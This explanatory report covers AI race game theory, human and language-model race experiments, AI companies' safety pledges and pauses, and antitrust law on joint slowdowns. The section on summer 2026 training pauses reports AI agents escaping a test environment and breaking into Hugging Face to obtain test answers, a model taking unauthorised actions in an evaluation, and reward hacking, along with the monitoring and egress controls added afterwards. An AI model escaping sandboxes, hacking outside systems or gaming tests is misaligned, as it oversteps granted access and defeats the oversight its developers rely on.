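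The critical number matters for policies that limit computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. With few firms, it can also make the outcome safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but with many firms it makes the outcome less safe. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A publicly funded project that put safety first could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. In the model, AI companies may also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up.

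Fewer developers would also find it easier to keep prices high, a cost that the race models leave out.

### People in a laboratory race

These models assume that firms calculate their best choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played the role of a technology company in one race against another participant.

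In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points every round: 1 each if both chose Safe, and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

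The winner then faced a possible setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (set at 10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Losers faced no risk and kept their points from the rounds.

Suppose each player must be either always safe or always unsafe. If the rival is safe, a safe player can expect 59 points and an unsafe one 121.6 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback, so being safe is better if the maximum risk is above 0.515. If the rival is unsafe, a safe player can expect only 5.4 points and an unsafe one 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback, so being unsafe is better unless the maximum risk is above 0.921. Between these two cutoffs, it is an equilibrium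 for both players to be safe and also for both to be unsafe, as in a stag hunt.

The cutoffs no longer apply if players can copy each other. A player who chooses Unsafe once and then copies an always-safe rival wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this carries only a 10% chance of a setback. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

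| Maximum risk | Equilibria if players are always safe or always unsafe | Equilibria if players can also copy their rival | People's Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both unsafe | Both start and remain unsafe | 64% |
| 60% | Both safe, or both unsafe | Both start and remain unsafe | 56% |
| 90% | Both safe, or both unsafe | Both start safe, then copy | 56% |

With copying allowed, the theory predicts almost entirely unsafe play at 60% and almost entirely safe play at 90%. People behaved the same way at both levels, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

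The rival's last move was a much better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. This fits the theory of repeated games, but it also means one unsafe choice can set off a run of them.

The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and only when Fernández Domingos and Han adjusted for players' first-round choices. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

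The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The rules also gave players who were behind an unusual reason to gamble, because only a winner could suffer a setback. A real AI disaster could also ruin firms that were behind.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same race between copies of a language model. The table shows how often each of five models chose Unsafe, with 20 players per model at each risk level.

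| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The Gemini models responded more strongly to the risk than people did, and GPT-5-nano was cautious even when caution had little benefit. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

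Each model also behaved more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every player's race into 11 common patterns, and all 11 appeared among the people. Every Opus 5 player that fitted a pattern fitted one of two, each of which began with both players being safe. Part of this uniformity may come from the set-up, since each model played against itself while people played against strangers.

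A model can choose Unsafe as often as people on average and still behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to people's, but its rival's last move carried 7% of the weight in a statistical prediction of its choices, compared with 48% for people. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe less than half as often as people did, yet its rival's last move carried 51% of the weight.

Models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often when the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks rather than averse to them. So the owner's description of the job could matter more than the danger itself. Small changes to a pricing agent's prompt can similarly change its prices.

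It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do much better.

Two of the models also raced in groups of three, four and five, and they did not choose Unsafe steadily more often as the groups grew. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. The points available in each round also changed with group size, so these figures don't isolate the effect of extra rivals.

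In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. With a prompt that encouraged risk-taking, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. This is probably because players that choose Unsafe more often move faster and so are more likely to be in front, not because leading made the model take more risks.

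## What rival AI companies have promised, done and shared

By late 2026, leading AI companies had made several promises of restraint, paused some of their training and worked on joint projects. This record can be compared with what models of the AI race predict about when companies would hold back. In judging each step, it helps to know what the company gave up, whether rivals could see that it had complied, and what followed if it broke its word. If keeping a promise requires no sacrifice, rivals learn little from it about how the company would behave under real temptation.

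### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made the most ambitious promise. In its 2018 charter, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that got close to AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI could lose its chance of winning the race by keeping this promise. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the promise corresponds to an enmity of 0 towards careful rivals, and teams with no enmity take no risks with safety. OpenAI later cited the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one way it had tried to align its own incentives with a good outcome.

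But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". In April 2026 it published new principles without the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The charter stayed on OpenAI's website with the promise still in it, so it is unclear whether the promise still stands. Outsiders can't tell whether any rival has met the condition, so they can't show that OpenAI has broken the promise.

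OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide what safeguards a dangerous model needs. In April 2025 it added a condition to the framework, announcing in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to find that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause allowing such adjustments drew criticism at the time.

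A conditional promise can be more useful than an unconditional one because, in a repeated game, a firm that tests only while its rival does gives the rival a reason to keep testing, unlike a firm that always tests. But OpenAI's clause is a poor threat, because the public would suffer much of the harm if OpenAI acted on it. The harm condition also becomes easier to meet as more companies drop their safeguards, since one more dangerous system adds less to the total risk when several are already on the market. The promise to acknowledge any change publicly is more helpful, because it would let rivals see when OpenAI had relaxed its rules.

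### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

The promise seems to have been fairly easy to keep at first. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, mainly against theft of its models and their use in making chemical or biological weapons. Announcing a new version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described the burden as reasonable. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, which suggests that one company's example can influence its rivals.

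Outsiders relied mostly on Anthropic itself to learn whether it was complying with its own policy. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days after a three-month deadline. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and its revised policy extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the same month it activated the stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, saying the models' capabilities did not warrant that protection. Anthropic published these changes, which may have been sensible, but they also show that a company that writes and enforces its own rules can change a rule instead of breaking it.

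On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Among its reasons was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove they were dangerous. Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a single company might be unable to implement the safeguards for more capable models, since a RAND report had found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

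Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The policy also contains three commitments that depend on competitors, and Anthropic kept them unchanged in the July 2026 version.

| Situation | Evidence needed | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | "Clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
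| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that it reduces risk significantly more and that Anthropic could match it at a comparable or lower cost | "Make a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |

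The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic announced in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met its threshold for such acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. The commitments may therefore matter soon.

Neither commitment applies when Anthropic is level with a rival that has weak safeguards, which is the most dangerous situation in race models. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, but does not promise one. The second commitment also requires confidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five, and Anthropic were 90% sure about each one independently, it would be only 59% sure about all of them.

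The first commitment is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model supports, because it applies when Anthropic is ahead. But Anthropic would stop waiting once it lost its lead, and in that model a temporary slowdown is worthwhile for a selfish firm only if the danger is high or its rival then holds back too.

According to the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was a binding promise. Whether or not the change was a breach, it hurt Anthropic mainly by damaging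 its reputation. Rivals also learned that a public safety policy can change before its most expensive requirements take effect.

### Offers to slow down together

Just over three months later, Anthropic proposed a joint slowdown. In a blog post on June 4, 2026, its employees Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI systems might soon be able to design and build their own successors. They wrote that if there were a way to check that others had really slowed or stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that "other developers at or near the frontier also did so", and "in a verifiable manner".

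This is an expectation, not a commitment, and it depends on systems that don't yet exist. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check on the others. A single developer that refused could therefore release Anthropic from its offer.

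A firm gives up little by making an offer like this. In the stag-hunt version of the test-or-ship game, a firm is better off if its rival tests, so it has a reason to encourage its rival to test whether or not it plans to do the same. The demand for verification makes Anthropic's offer more credible than a bare promise, since Anthropic would have to accept the same checks.

OpenAI made a similar proposal the following week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

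On July 28 employees of several rival companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back work with other countries on ways of pacing AI. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signers (akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Google and Meta are much larger than Anthropic and OpenAI, so the difference in the share of staff who signed is even larger. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, and 267 people signed anonymously.

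The statement did not call for any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, said that "they don't want a pause" but are concerned about the technology's progress (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

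If the companies meant what they said, their situation is closer to a stag hunt than to the classic prisoner's dilemma Axios describes. A company that would slow down if its rivals verifiably did mainly needs assurance that they will.

### Training pauses after the summer's incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some AI training in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

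These pauses are better evidence than statements, because a company that stops training gives up some progress. The loss was probably modest. In Gan's baseline, a month's delay reduces a lab's expected payoff by 2.75%, so a complete two-week stop would reduce it by a little over 1%, and a partial stop by less.

Each company also had a strong reason of its own to pause. Both traced the behaviour partly to the environments in which they trained models by trial and error, where a model can learn to win rewards in ways its developers did not intend. During and after the pauses, they added controls. OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the work automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent attempts to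 escape a test and then alerts a human. A company might do all this to avoid another embarrassing attack even if it had no rivals.

Some people in the industry credited the joint statement for the pauses. The order of events is consistent with this, but the incidents alone could have led the companies to pause. Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's, and rivals learned the details from the companies' announcements. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

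The Hugging Face break-in also tested an existing promise. OpenAI had pledged that if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy, it would pause development until it could build better controls. According to Nolan's July report, several outside experts believed the incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI did deactivate the unreleased model involved and restrict researchers' access to it. Rivals can't respond to a broken promise if only the company that made it can say whether it was broken.

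### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. They agreed to internal safety controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The agreement is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

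At first the Accord had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that in October the administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. By December 31 each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. There are no penalties for missing this deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that further deadlines in January cover standards for controls and reviews by boards.

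Six rivals could agree to hire auditors because they would give up very little compared with slowing down. Audits could still help with visibility, since an auditor with access to internal models might learn of a hidden advance long before a competitor would. If the auditor could tell others, that would shorten the deployment lag. Much will depend on what auditors may see and publish, and each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay for it.

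The lack of penalties may matter less because the government has other ways to pressure these companies. Earlier in the summer, it had used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. It had also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company that ignored the Accord might reasonably fear similar treatment, although the government has not publicly linked such measures to the Accord. In early December, the Accord's first deadline was still weeks away.

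### Where rivals already work together

AI companies cooperate much more readily when none of them has to slow down. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. For example, if one company discovers a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, it can warn the others before criminals try it on their models.

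A company that shares such a warning loses little, since customers rarely choose a chatbot because its rival is easier to trick. It can also expect useful warnings in return. Companies still have some temptation to take warnings without giving any, and other members would struggle to notice if one kept quiet. This makes the arrangement a mild prisoner's dilemma. It probably works because the temptation is small, as in the low-advantage condition that Askell and colleagues describe.

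In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, though they rarely gave wrong answers.

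This was close to barter. Each company gave the other access to its models in return for a fresh look at their faults, and each could withdraw access if the other didn't reciprocate. Because the models were already public, neither company revealed how far ahead it was. The exchange risked bad publicity, so each company had more to lose than it would from a private warning, but it put no limit on either company's next model.

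A dispute at about the same time shows how quickly a company can punish a rival's breach when it controls something the rival values. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' systems was standard practice in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for safety testing.

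Rivals also share technical standards. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside data and software. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. Google also released the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different companies communicate, and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software.

Choosing a standard is a coordination game. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both use one protocol, 2 if both use another and 0 if they choose differently. Even if two companies disagree about which protocol is better, neither gains by abandoning the one the other uses, so they can keep to an agreement without threats, monitoring or trust in each other's goodwill. A company could still gain by steering a standard towards its own products, so control of the standard can matter even when everyone wants one.

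The largest example is Anthropic's purchase of computing power from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete directly with Claude. Anthropic agreed to the $45 billion deal in April 2026, according to Jing, a former employee of the Federal Trade Commission, writing in ProMarket. A trade like this can benefit both companies without either agreeing to compete less. If a group of computers would earn SpaceX $10 million a month running its own models and would earn Anthropic $15 million, any monthly rent between those figures leaves both better off. Each company can also enforce the contract in court, which it can't do with a rival's published safety policy.

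Jing argues that the deal could harm competition. A supplier of computing power can learn when its customer trains new models and what research it is pursuing. SpaceX could also gain leverage over Anthropic by raising prices or limiting capacity at a critical time. The deal might even weaken SpaceX's incentive to compete. If a customer paying $100 a month switches from Claude to Grok, and Anthropic would have spent $40 of that on SpaceX's computers, SpaceX gains only $60. If Anthropic's payments to SpaceX are fixed in advance, this effect would be weak until the companies negotiate a new contract.

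These worries are about what could happen, and Jing presents no evidence that SpaceX has misused its position. But the deal illustrates how cooperation between AI companies can hurt their customers. It could also speed up or slow down the race, since it gives Anthropic more computing power to train models and gives SpaceX a financial interest in Anthropic's survival.

### Two readings of the record

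Critics accuse AI companies of talking about safety while racing each other. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while trying to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. Over 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

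The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they agreed on the accusation more than on a remedy. The company they criticized had made an unusually strong promise and then withdrawn it. If companies that never promised to pause attract less blame, the next company may decide it is safer not to promise anything.

Other sceptics saw Anthropic's warning as business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company made its June offer while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. A claim that its models may soon build their successors could impress investors as well as alarm regulators.

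The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that Anthropic could act to slow AI down without waiting for other companies. The company with the best model could agree not to use it for research on frontier AI, while letting everyone else use it. Howard does not want to slow AI down himself, and was describing an option for a company that does. The proposal would remove one advantage of having the best model. Howard suggests it would stop progress, but it might not, because rivals could use the model to overtake the leader, and would then have to accept the same rule.

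Anthropic argues in its defence that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because if others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

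The race models support part of this defence. In the pacing model, slowing down alone directly reduces the danger only if the firm is ahead. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe, but Gan assumes that all the labs are equally careful. If the lab that slowed down were much more careful than the others, the benefit would be smaller and could disappear. Whether slowing down alone would help therefore depends on how far ahead a company is and how much more careful it is than its rivals, and a company that wants to keep going is a poor judge of both.

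The record so far doesn't show which reading is right. A company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown and one that only wanted to appear careful could both have made the June offer, endorsed the July statement and continued to train new models. They would be easier to tell apart if a company accepted a disadvantage before its rivals did, for instance by letting outsiders track its most advanced internal models. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to review what had gone wrong. Those reviews let outsiders examine past failures, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would need to know what the companies are training now.

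## Competition law and agreements between AI developers

US law might forbid AI companies to agree to slow down, even if they could check that their rivals had complied. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against anticompetitive agreements, bans every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Companies violate this section only if they make an agreement. If the two sellers of AI subscriptions agree to raise their price from $4 to $6, they have committed a crime. If each seller's software separately sets the price at $6, they have probably broken no law, although buyers pay just as much. The same companies may break the law if they agree to test their next models for an extra month, even though the testing makes the public safer.

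### Agreements and parallel conduct

An agreement doesn't have to be in writing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a Justice Department manual under which an "understanding or meeting of the minds" between competitors is enough. Companies that merely watch each other and make similar choices have not agreed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional phone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court ruled against the customers because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out.

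This requirement can end a case before trial. In September 2026 a federal judge in New York permanently dismissed price-fixing claims against the world's three dominant makers of concrete additives. The buyers had not adequately alleged a conspiracy or synchronised price increases in the US, according to Law360's *Concrete Giants Duck Price-Fixing MDL Again, For Good*.

If there was an agreement, how the court judges it depends on its type. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, whatever the reasons for them. Lawyers call such agreements illegal *per se*. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms.

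### From shared findings to a joint pause

Two companies that exchange test results, or warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, probably do not break competition law. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead expects most cooperation of this kind to survive under the rule of reason. The danger is that the companies also reveal other information. If A lets B test an unreleased model, B may be able to work out when A will launch it, and may compete less hard until then. Felstead suggests that this risk may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, though rivals also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased ones.

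The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to research that competitors carry out together under a contract. Courts must judge this research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit their liability to the actual damage instead of the usual three times that amount. Informal sharing might not qualify because there is no contract. In 2015 Congress went further for cybersecurity by exempting exchanges of threat information from antitrust law altogether. Felstead proposes an equivalent exemption for exchanges of information about AI risks.

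A common test standard is also fairly safe legally. The research act guarantees that courts will judge organisations that develop standards under the rule of reason, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the companies that take part in them. If developers agree on how to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, each is still free to decide what to do about the result. But if they also promise not to release a model that fails, that is an agreement about output.

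Agreeing to delay a release is much riskier. The agreement keeps a product from customers for a time, so a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it per se. The research act doesn't cover such an agreement, because it excludes those that restrict the marketing or distribution of products. The promise that would raise both firms' payoffs from 1 to 3 in the first test-or-ship table is a promise to delay release.

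A pause in training affects customers less directly, since a company may never sell the model it is training. Felstead still counts agreements to limit development as limits on output. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers pause work on similar models whenever one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead assesses four versions of this scheme.

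| Version | What commits the companies | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure only | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the companies | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each company's own contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

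Companies A and B can each sign a contract with a shared auditor and none with each other. But if A's model fails the audit, B must stop work too, so the separate contracts have much the same effect as a joint one. The auditor resembles the supplier in a hub-and-spoke arrangement, the role RealPage allegedly played for landlords. Objective tests that leave the auditor no discretion would help the companies argue for the rule of reason.

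The difference between a lawful unilateral decision and an illegal agreement can be small. OpenAI's charter, for example, promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing by its own choice, but it would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it. Felstead thinks the result could be an illegal agreement to limit output.

### Evidence of restraint is evidence of agreement

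Anything that makes a joint pause credible to rivals also makes it easier to prove in court. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead points out that commitments, notices, checks and penalties for cheating would help prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Companies could leave them out to reduce the legal risk, but a pause that nobody can check is hard to sustain in race models.

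In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, however, both firms hold back without promising each other anything. If every developer decided separately to admit outside evaluators and publish the evaluators' findings, rivals could see one another's restraint without agreeing to it. This would be legally safer than a contract, though a plaintiff could still argue that the companies had reached an understanding through those publications.

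### How a court might treat safety

Felstead does not conclude that a joint pause would definitely be illegal. Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with, or to industries that cannot offer their product without some agreement between rivals. The Supreme Court declined to apply it to college football in 1984 because teams can't play each other without common rules, but it still struck down the colleges' plan to limit televised games.

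Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was better. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them. A pause that starts with a failed test and ends when the developer fixes the fault is also a much narrower restraint than a standing ban on competitive bidding.

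A company's lawyers may advise against a pause that would probably be legal, because the cost of being wrong is high. Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not object. If a court found that a three-month delay had cost each of 10 million subscribers $5 a month, the companies would owe $450 million, three times the subscribers' losses.

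### The law in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and specifically mentions those that limit technical development. It also bans "concerted practices", which can include exchanges of sensitive information even if the companies promise each other nothing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

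EU law has no strict equivalent of the per se rule. Companies can defend any agreement by showing that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Developers could therefore defend a joint pause on its merits, but they would have to persuade the Commission or a court that slower development counts as progress. An EU regulation on joint research, quoted in Felstead's 2025 paper, lists "a quicker launch" of new products among the benefits of cooperation, which gives little support to the case for a pause.

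### Amodei's request for a waiver

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a three-step plan for pacing AI. First, each company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

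Amodei suggested that the US government could mediate or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to start giving people confidence in its work.

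The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. Companies can already do a lot to build confidence, such as sharing findings and testing each other's models, but agreeing to limit progress is legally much riskier. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

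A waiver from federal regulators would not fully protect companies from antitrust lawsuits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, can say that they don't intend to sue, and the department can review a particular plan in advance. But only an act of Congress could stop customers or states from suing. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill.

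The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration called the companies' effort "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they sought as broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver that covered only conversations would be far narrower, since conversations restrict nothing by themselves.

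New official guidelines would be a more modest step. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, over Ferguson's dissent. By July 2026 they were working on replacements, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three independent research efforts could take its place. A pause by all the leading developers would leave no such alternatives, so the new guidelines would have to address safety directly to be of much use.

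In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety. One answer it offered them was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles can already recognise genuine and narrowly tailored cooperation. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that the experts weighed whether existing law is enough or regulators should give clearer guidance.

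### The subscribers' lawsuit

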